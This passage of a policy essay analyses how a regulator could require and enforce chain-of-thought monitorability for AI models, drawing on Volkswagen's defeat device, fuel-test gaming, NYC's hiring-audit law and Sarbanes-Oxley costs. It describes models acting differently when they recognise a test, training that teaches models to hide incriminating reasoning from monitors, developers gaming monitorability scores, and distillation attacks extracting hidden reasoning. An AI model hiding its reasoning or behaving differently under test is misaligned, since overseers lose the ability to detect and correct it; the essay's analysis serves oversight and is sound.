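Larch could do something similar by choosing its tests. Suppose its monitor catches 90% of sabotage that takes long reasoning and 40% of sabotage that takes little. If the trials are split evenly between the two kinds, Larch scores 65%. If four-fifths of them need long reasoning, it scores 80% with the same model and monitor. The score could also rise if the model refuses the harder trials and refusals aren't counted.

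This is a prediction. Developers use different monitorability tests, but there is no public evidence that any developer chose its tests to get a better score.

A regulator could prevent it by fixing the mix of trials and publishing separate results for long and short reasoning. It could also require developers to register each test before running it, so that they couldn't quietly drop bad results. Registration would create paperwork for researchers and might discourage some of the many small experiments they run. A fixed mix would also be easier to train for.

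### Passing only the test

Volkswagen equipped about 590,000 American vehicles with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emission controls on only during them, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University found that the cars' emissions differed between tests and the road.

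Carmakers can also get misleading results without fraud. After 2007, Europe set binding limits on new cars' carbon emissions, based on a laboratory test of fuel consumption. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the official figures with fuel purchases by more than 250,000 Dutch drivers. The drivers paid with a company card and entered their mileage at the pump, so the researchers could calculate how far each car went on a litre.

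The gap between official and real consumption was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007. For 2014 models it averaged more than 50%, and the pattern was similar for every carmaker. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false. To illustrate, suppose official consumption falls from 6 litres per 100 kilometres to 4, while real consumption falls from 6.6 to 6. The cars appear to save 2 litres but save only 0.6, so 70% of the apparent gain is false.

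The test rules let carmakers remove optional equipment to make the car lighter, tape over its seams, take off the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres. Carmakers also paid the laboratories that ran the tests. Most of the Dutch drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That alone wouldn't explain why the gap grew so much.

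In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, gaming made it cheaper to meet the standard, and for buyers the resulting lower prices usually outweighed the harm from misleading fuel figures. The extra emissions harmed everyone else. Larch's customers might also be content with a cheaper model whose monitorability score was too high, so a regulator shouldn't count on them to complain.

Two predicted tactics resemble what carmakers have done. Larch could legally do the equivalent of taping a car's seams by taking the test under the most favourable settings. It could have its model reason at length for the evaluator, which generally makes it easier to monitor, and then sell it with a much shorter reasoning setting. Larch could also add loops after the test, which would be closer to what Volkswagen did if the law required the tested and deployed models to match.

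UK AISI's results showed that some models already behave differently when they recognise a test. This behaviour is harder to punish than Volkswagen's fraud. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the test, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. A language model can learn to do this in training without anyone at Larch intending it, and there may be no incriminating code or email to find.

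One remedy is to use tests that the developer hasn't seen. A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA announced that it would add screening for software that detects emissions tests to its compliance checks. A drawback of undisclosed tests for AI is that Larch can't challenge a badly designed test without seeing it. If the evaluator runs the test on Larch's computers, Larch may also be able to record the questions, and the regulator would then have to keep paying for new ones.

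The other remedy is to check deployed models at random. Suppose Larch saves $80 million a year by using a less readable configuration for a tenth of its traffic, and that an inspector who samples any of that traffic will recognise it. The chance of detection after *n* random checks is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so more checks make a smaller penalty sufficient:

| Random checks a year | Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter Larch |
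|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $800 million |
| 10 | 65% | $123 million |
| 30 | 96% | $84 million |

Thirty checks cost little compared with the penalty they replace. But while researchers can test a car on the road without the maker's help, an inspector would need Larch to provide raw CoTs from real work, which may contain customers' secrets. The inspector could start with Larch's internal agents, or with customers who agree to take part, but Larch would then know which traffic to keep readable.

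### Staying outside the law

A firm that can decide a law doesn't apply to it can skip the required test instead of gaming it. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers some of the software employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software for race and sex bias every year, and they must post a summary of the results online. The main statistic is the impact ratio. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum.

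For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audit results as a job applicant might. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The law covers only software whose output an employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than anything else, or uses to overrule other evidence, so it can apply to one employer and not to another that uses the same software. It is therefore impossible to say how many of the other employers broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

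Some of the employers with no audit were probably right to consider themselves exempt. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, explains that employers can properly do so as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions. *Null Compliance* is named for the resulting problem that outsiders cannot tell from a missing audit whether an employer is exempt or breaking the law.

The published audits also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, hiring tools fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

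An employer could have a sensible financial reason to withhold an audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If publishing a poor ratio created a 10% chance of losing a $10 million discrimination case, the expected cost would be $1 million. Withholding the audit would then cost less, even if the employer was certain to pay the full fine.

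Published audits can also hide problems through missing data. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Most did not report ratios that suggested a violation of the 0.8 rule, but many could have if they had included every applicant's race and sex. For example, suppose software advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. If another 20 rejected applicants were women who didn't give their sex, the true ratio is (42/120)/(50/100) = 0.7.

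The city did little to make up for these weaknesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The responsible agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

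A monitorability law could have similar gaps. If it covered only models that a developer sells, Larch could keep its least readable model for internal use, perhaps to write much of the company's code. If it covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, Larch could use slightly less computing. Developers already use some models only internally, and Anthropic has trained leading models below that threshold. But neither fact shows that a developer was trying to avoid a law, and training below the threshold may just be efficient.

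The simplest remedy is to require a developer that considers a model exempt to file a short signed statement explaining why. The regulator could check the statement and punish the developer if it was false. The same requirement would burden a very large number of employers in New York, but only a few companies build frontier models. Closing the gaps themselves would have greater drawbacks. A lower computing threshold would cover more harmless models, and a rule on internal models would give inspectors access to research that developers guard closely.

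Developers also need some protection when they report bad results, or they may prefer to pay the fine for not reporting. A law could bar the regulator from fining Larch for a low score and prevent plaintiffs from using the score alone as proof of negligence. This would encourage honest reporting, but it could deprive people harmed by Larch's agents of useful evidence. Protecting Larch from fines but not lawsuits would leave those people better off but give Larch more reason to withhold low scores.

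### When the score becomes the target

Taping over a car's seams for a fuel test makes the official figure wrong, but it doesn't change how much fuel the car burns on the road, which a driver can still measure at the pump. With a chain of thought, the regulator scores the same text that a monitor needs as evidence. If Larch trains its model to get a higher score, the training can make that text less truthful, so a performance standard could destroy the monitorability it is supposed to measure.

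The risk depends on which score the law rewards. If it rewards CoTs that a grader finds clear and complete, Larch could add the grader's mark to the training reward. The model might then learn to write a tidy explanation for every answer, including answers it reached another way. If the law rewards catching planted sabotage, Larch could train the model to confess in its CoT whenever a task looks planted. The most dangerous score would be one that improves when the monitor raises fewer alarms. If Larch trained on that score, it would punish the model for incriminating thoughts, and in Baker and colleagues' experiments, such punishment taught models to hide them.

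Suppose Larch's monitor goes from catching 60% of planted sabotage to catching 90%, while its catch rate for real sabotage falls from 60% to 30%. The regulator would see only the improvement on planted sabotage. Customers might give the agent more access because of that improvement, which would leave them less safe than if there had been no standard.

Training for a score doesn't always have this effect, since monitorability collapsed in the Google DeepMind experiments only when the two rewards conflicted. But it is hard to predict which of thousands of training tasks will create a conflict. The experiments also don't show how a developer would respond to a legal standard, since no law yet sets a monitorability score.

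Larch could also put pressure on the CoT without including the score in the reward, by training many versions of the model and releasing the one that scores best. In a mild form, this is good practice and fits the Frontier Model Forum's norms. But the more versions Larch tries, the more likely it is to choose one that happens to do well on the test without being easier to monitor in real work.

A process rule avoids making the score a target. If the law forbids Larch to reward or punish the content of the CoT, Larch can't use such training to make the CoT look better, and the regulator can still test how readable the model is. But Larch would lose some useful training and have to let inspectors see its training logs, and better base models could still make its models less readable.

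Developers could also keep a copy of each model from before its main reinforcement learning, so evaluators could check for changes in how openly it reasons. Storage should be cheap, but the extra tests would cost more, and thieves could steal any stored copy. The comparison would also be hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to do more of its reasoning in its activations may write less for reasons unrelated to the score.

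The cases of mandatory disclosure suggested that a bad score changes what firms do only if it has consequences. But the larger the consequences, the more Larch gains by training for the score. Regulators could compromise by responding to a low score with closer inspection or limits on what the model may do unsupervised, and reserving the largest penalties for false reports and forbidden training. Larch would still want a high score, but it would gain less from faking one. The drawback is that a developer could honestly report a poor score, accept the inspection and keep selling the model.

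## Who bears the costs of transparency

A developer charged for an inspection under a transparency rule may recover some of the money from its customers. Other losses never appear on a bill. Rivals can pick up ideas from published reasoning, and people with no connection to the developer can be harmed when nobody can tell what a model is doing.

### From developers to customers

In a competitive market, the share of a small cost increase that customers pay is

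share passed on = *S*/(*S* + *D*)

Here *S* is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which developers sell more when the price rises by 1%. *D* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which customers buy less. The side that responds less to price pays the larger share of the cost, whichever side the government charges.

Suppose AI developers sell 1,000 answers for $10 and spend $5 of that on computing. A rule then requires models to write out more of their reasoning, which raises computing costs by 20%, or $1 per 1,000 answers. If the elasticity of supply is 3 and the elasticity of demand is 1, customers pay three-quarters of the increase, so the price rises to $10.75 and developers bear the other 25 cents. Sales fall by about 7.5%.

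The result depends heavily on the elasticities, which are invented here:

| Situation | *S* | *D* | Customers' share | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers have few alternatives | 3 | 0.5 | 86% | $10.86 |
| The rule covers every developer | 3 | 1 | 75% | $10.75 |
| The rule covers only some developers | 3 | 9 | 25% | $10.25 |

The formula is only a rough guide to frontier models because few companies sell them. For example, a monopolist with constant unit costs and a straight-line demand curve would pass on half of any increase in those costs.

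A shortage of chips would make a bigger difference. If developers already use every chip they can get, 20% more computing per answer means about 17% fewer answers. With a demand elasticity of 1, customers would bid the price up from $10 to about $12, an increase of twice the $1 of extra cost. The owners of the chips would earn more than before the rule.

### Why audits weigh more on small developers

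An audit costs about the same no matter how many answers a developer sells. Suppose a year of tests and audits costs $3 million. Larch sells 200 billion answers a year for $2 billion, so the audit adds 1.5 cents per 1,000 answers. Aspen, a much smaller developer, sells 3 billion answers a year for $30 million. The same audit costs Aspen $1 per 1,000 answers, as much as the 20% rise in computing costs. Aspen can't pass this cost on to its customers, because they could switch to Larch, whose costs have barely changed. If Aspen had been making an 8% profit, or $2.4 million a year, it would now lose $600,000 a year.

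The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, offers good evidence on costs of this kind. It made publicly traded companies assess their internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of their accounts. Section 404 of the Act also requires an outside auditor to examine those controls. The SEC let companies delay complying if their public float, the value of shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million.

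*The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this threshold to measure the cost of compliance, comparing 301 companies just above and just below it in 2004. Some companies might have shrunk their float to avoid complying, so Iliev used their 2002 float, from before the SEC announced the threshold, to predict which ones would have to comply. Compliance raised audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for a company worth $135 million. It also led companies to report their earnings more cautiously, but on balance the rule reduced the market value of small firms.

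These costs lasted. In a 2019 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues describe a similar comparison for 2004 to 2015. Companies that needed the auditor's report paid 50% more in audit fees and spent 25% more on sales and administration. The researchers found no evidence that the audits made the companies' accounts more reliable.

A survey of financial executives by the SEC (2009) found somewhat more favorable results. The average cost of compliance fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million after the SEC and the audit regulator simplified the rules in 2007, and 73% of respondents said compliance had improved their internal controls. But most of those who compared the costs with the benefits thought the costs were greater. Smaller companies paid less in dollars but more relative to their assets, and among those below the $75 million threshold, the fall in costs was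 not statistically significant.

McCallen and colleagues also found lower audit costs in 2009 and 2010, but they rose again in 2011 after regulators began to look harder at auditors' work. Some of the savings may therefore have come from less careful auditing. If the price of a monitorability audit drops quickly, a regulator should check whether auditors have become more efficient or are just doing less.

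### Firms that leave and firms that stop innovating

An American company with fewer than 300 registered shareholders can stop filing reports with the SEC while its shares continue to trade. Investors call this going dark. *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) identified 484 companies that did this between 1998 and 2004, about 300 of them in the last two years of that period, after Sarbanes-Oxley.

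Managers usually said they wanted to save money, but share prices fell by about 10% on average when investors learned of the decision. Leuz and colleagues found support for two explanations. Many of the companies were small and in financial trouble, so investors learned from the decision that the companies' prospects were worse than they had thought. Others had weak boards and plenty of spare cash, which suggests that insiders wanted less scrutiny. Few companies kept up even cheap disclosures, such as posting results on a website, so cost can't have been the whole reason. The fall was smaller for banks, which still had to report to their own regulators.

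A regulator would face the same two explanations if a developer moved a model to internal use to escape a monitorability law. The evidence on banks suggests that regulators could partly remedy this by continuing to require confidential reports on models that the public can no longer buy.

Disclosure can also discourage companies from developing new products, because competitors learn which ones are profitable. European countries require larger companies to publish full accounts and let smaller ones publish much less, but the size thresholds differ by country. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) used these differences to study up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018. It applied each country's thresholds to the same Europe-wide distribution of firms in each industry, to avoid confusing the effect of the rules with differences in company size.

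When a country's disclosure rules covered 10 percentage points more of an industry's firms, the share of firms that introduced something new fell by 1.8 points, or about 5% of the average share. The average firm's innovation spending fell by 16%, but the industry's total spending did not fall. Small firms mostly cut back, while some larger ones spent more. Firms also benefited from information their competitors, suppliers and customers had to disclose. Without that benefit, the share of innovating firms would have fallen by 2.3 points.

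Germany provides a second test, because it barely enforced its reporting rules until 2007. After enforcement began, innovation fell most in local markets with only one or two firms, where firms had few reports from others to learn from. But Breuer and colleagues acknowledge that the shift towards large firms may partly result from how Europe wrote its rules. The largest firms had to report everywhere, so a stricter threshold gave them new information about smaller rivals without adding to their own reporting duties.

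A monitorability law would probably reverse that last feature, since it would cover the largest developers first. Larch would reveal something about its methods, and Aspen could learn from the disclosure. The effect on total innovation is hard to predict, because Larch might invest less in new designs while Aspen made better use of existing ones.

### What rivals can learn from written reasoning

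Larch's raw chains of thought would give Alder far more to copy than a monitorability score would. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one. If that output includes written reasoning, the weaker model learns how to reach the answer as well as what the answer is.

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, identifies two reasons why OpenAI chose to hide its models' chains of thought. OpenAI worried that showing users the reasoning would create pressure to tidy it up, a concern Korbak and colleagues share, and that competitors could use the reasoning to copy its models. A developer that hides reasoning mainly to protect its profits can therefore publicly justify the decision as support for monitoring.

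Distillation is a real threat, however. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. (Anthropic adds that distillation is often legitimate, and that developers routinely distill their own models into cheaper ones.) According to Just Security, OpenAI and Google disclosed similar attempts the same month.

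Some copiers target a model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from early July 2026, manipulated the company's models into reproducing protected reasoning without breaking its encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published that November, describes the company's defences. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, attacks extracted protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54.0% of the time and from GPT-6.2 Astra 0.2% of the time. OpenAI also trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and they did better when they learned from exact reasoning than from summaries.

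Hiding the exact text may protect less than these figures suggest. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, whereas a real copier would keep training the model. After reinforcement learning, simple attacks using data easily available to customers improved a model's reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden text. OpenAI's student models had only a little reinforcement learning, so the two results may not conflict.

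If Javaheri and colleagues are right, Larch would lose less by publishing raw CoTs than it claims, because competitors can already get much of the benefit without them. But Javaheri and colleagues also argue that any defence probably fails if it leaks enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately, so Larch could instead stop showing customers even summaries.

Restricting who can read the CoTs reduces the cost much more reliably. Suppose Larch would lose $100 million in sales if its competitors obtained them. Publishing them would make most of that loss almost certain. If a single evaluator reads them on Larch's own computers, with a 2% chance of a leak each year, the expected annual loss is $2 million. With ten evaluators, each with an independent 2% chance, the chance of a leak rises to 18% and the expected loss to about $18 million. A regulator therefore has a reason to keep the number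 of readers small, even though a second group of evaluators would help keep the first honest.

Restricted access leaves out customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the chain of thought often shows the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. Asimov's Addendum proposes graded access, with full reasoning for businesses that use AI in critical work, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and auditable records for regulators. These businesses would be the hardest group to include, since a competitor can pose as a customer. As a compromise, a customer could run its own monitor on Larch's servers and receive only the alarms, but it would have to trust Larch to run the monitor properly.

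### Users, open-weight developers and people who wait

Users pay for transparency with some of their privacy, because a model often repeats what they tell it in its reasoning. Schneier (2026), in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, reproduces the summary of a study that decoded 315,320 blocks of hidden reasoning from logs that programmers had posted online, unaware of what the blocks contained. The researchers found 367 pieces of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords. That is only about one piece of personal data for every 860 blocks, but at the same rate an archive of a billion blocks would contain more than a million. (Programmers' public logs may not be typical of what other users type.)

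Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. A rule about architecture or planted tests therefore intrudes less on users' privacy than one that opens their conversations to inspectors. Larch could also delete CoTs after a few months to protect privacy, but investigators would then be unable to read them if a failure came to light later.

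Developers of open-weight models have a different problem, because anyone can download and change their models. Aspen could release a model that passes every test, and a stranger could fine-tune it the next day to hide its reasoning. Ansari finds that such fine-tuning removes controls built into the model, while controls on the platform that runs it can survive. A law that held Aspen responsible for every later version would in effect forbid open release. It would be fairer to test the version Aspen publishes and make whoever modifies it responsible for the changes, although many of those people would be hard to find.

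In other respects, transparency is less of a burden for open-weight developers. Users can read an open-weight model's full CoT on their own computers, so the developer has little to keep secret. DeepSeek showed users the whole CoT of its R1 model, and Asimov's Addendum reports that the feature was hugely popular. Outsiders can also inspect the architecture and run the tests without asking permission, which makes an audit easier to arrange.

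A domestic developer whose rivals aren't covered by the rule can recover only 25 cents of each extra dollar of cost from its customers, and its sales fall by about 22.5% (last row of the pass-through table). If the rule covered every model sold in the country, wherever its developer is based, foreign and domestic companies would compete on equal terms there. This wouldn't help Larch in export markets, where its competitors could still sell less readable models at a lower price.

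Delaying a better model hurts the people who would have used it. If Larch's next model is worth $5 million a week more to its users than the current one, a four-week delay for testing costs them $20 million. They would lose less if Alder already sold an equally good model, or if evaluators tested Larch's model while it was still being trained. Sales can't measure the loss to some people, such as a patient whose doctors would have found the right diagnosis a month earlier.

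### Who pays for opacity

Leaving models unreadable also does harm, mainly to outsiders affected by failures that nobody detected. A warranty for Larch's customers wouldn't cover these outsiders, who also get none of the savings from the cheaper model.

Suppose Larch's agents would do $1 billion of harm to outsiders each year if no monitor caught anything. If a monitor catches 90% of that harm with the readable model but only 60% with the less readable one, the harm left is $100 million with the first and $400 million with the second. The less readable model therefore costs outsiders $300 million more a year. If readability adds $1 to the cost of every 1,000 answers, it would cost about $200 million across Larch's 200 billion answers, ignoring the fall in sales. Customers would pay $150 million of that and Larch $50 million.

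On these numbers the rule is worth having, but the people who would pay for it are better placed to object than the companies it would protect are to support it. Larch knows exactly what it would lose, and a customer that buys 10 million answers a year can see its bill would rise by $7,500. The ten companies that might each lose $30 million to an undetected attack don't yet know they are the ones at risk, so they are unlikely to lobby for the rule. After an attack, they may also lack the evidence to sue.

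With $500 million of potential harm, the same calculation gives a benefit of only $150 million, less than the $200 million cost.

### Ways to shift the burden

Exempting small companies would protect Aspen, but it would give companies near the threshold a reason to stay small. *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation* (Dharmapala, 2016) uses about 161,000 annual reports of public float from 1993 to 2015. Before Sarbanes-Oxley, the number of reports around $75 million was not unusual. Afterwards, there were 257 more reports just below that threshold than the 1,334 that the general pattern predicted. Dharmapala estimates from this that compliance had a net cost of $4 million to $6 million over several years for a company near the threshold. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that some companies stayed below the threshold by investing less and paying out more cash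 to shareholders.

For AI, size is also a poor measure of danger, since a small company might build a very capable model. The law could require testing based on a model's capability and divide the cost according to company revenue. If testing Larch and Aspen costs $3 million each, a levy of about 0.3% on both companies' revenue would raise the $6 million. Larch would pay $5.91 million and Aspen about $89,000. Larch would reasonably complain that it was paying for a competitor's audit, but Aspen would have no size threshold to stay below.

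Taxpayers could cover some or all of the testing instead. This is easiest to justify where outsiders get most of the benefit, and it means developers don't pay their own examiners. Public funding is less suited to making models readable, because the government would struggle to judge a fair price, as it did with phone companies under CALEA. Even if testing were free, customers and developers would still pay for the extra computing.

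Phasing in the duties gives small developers time to learn from larger ones. The SEC's survey found that the cost of compliance, relative to a company's assets, fell with experience. But a temporary exemption can become permanent. The SEC kept extending the delay for small companies until 2010, when Congress permanently excused them from the auditor's examination. AI models also change so quickly that a three-year delay could exempt several generations. It might be better to require every covered developer to report its scores immediately and delay only the more expensive duties, such as embedded evaluations.

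A narrower rule could apply only to high-stakes work, such as agents that can move money or change other companies' software. If a tenth of Larch's answers involve such work, the average extra cost drops from $1 to 10 cents per 1,000 answers. Larch would save this much only if it could make the same model more readable when necessary, for example by having it reason for longer. Training a second model instead would add a large fixed cost, which Aspen might be unable to afford. Customers would also have a reason to describe risky work as routine.

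The law could instead start with the models that developers use internally. Customers would pay little more at first, because only the developer's own agents would need the extra computing, and inspectors could read those agents' CoTs without opening customers' conversations. Most of the burden would fall on the developer, whose research would become slower or more expensive, and the public would eventually share some of it by waiting longer for new models. But a rule limited to internal use would not help a company attacked by an agent that one of Larch's customers was running.
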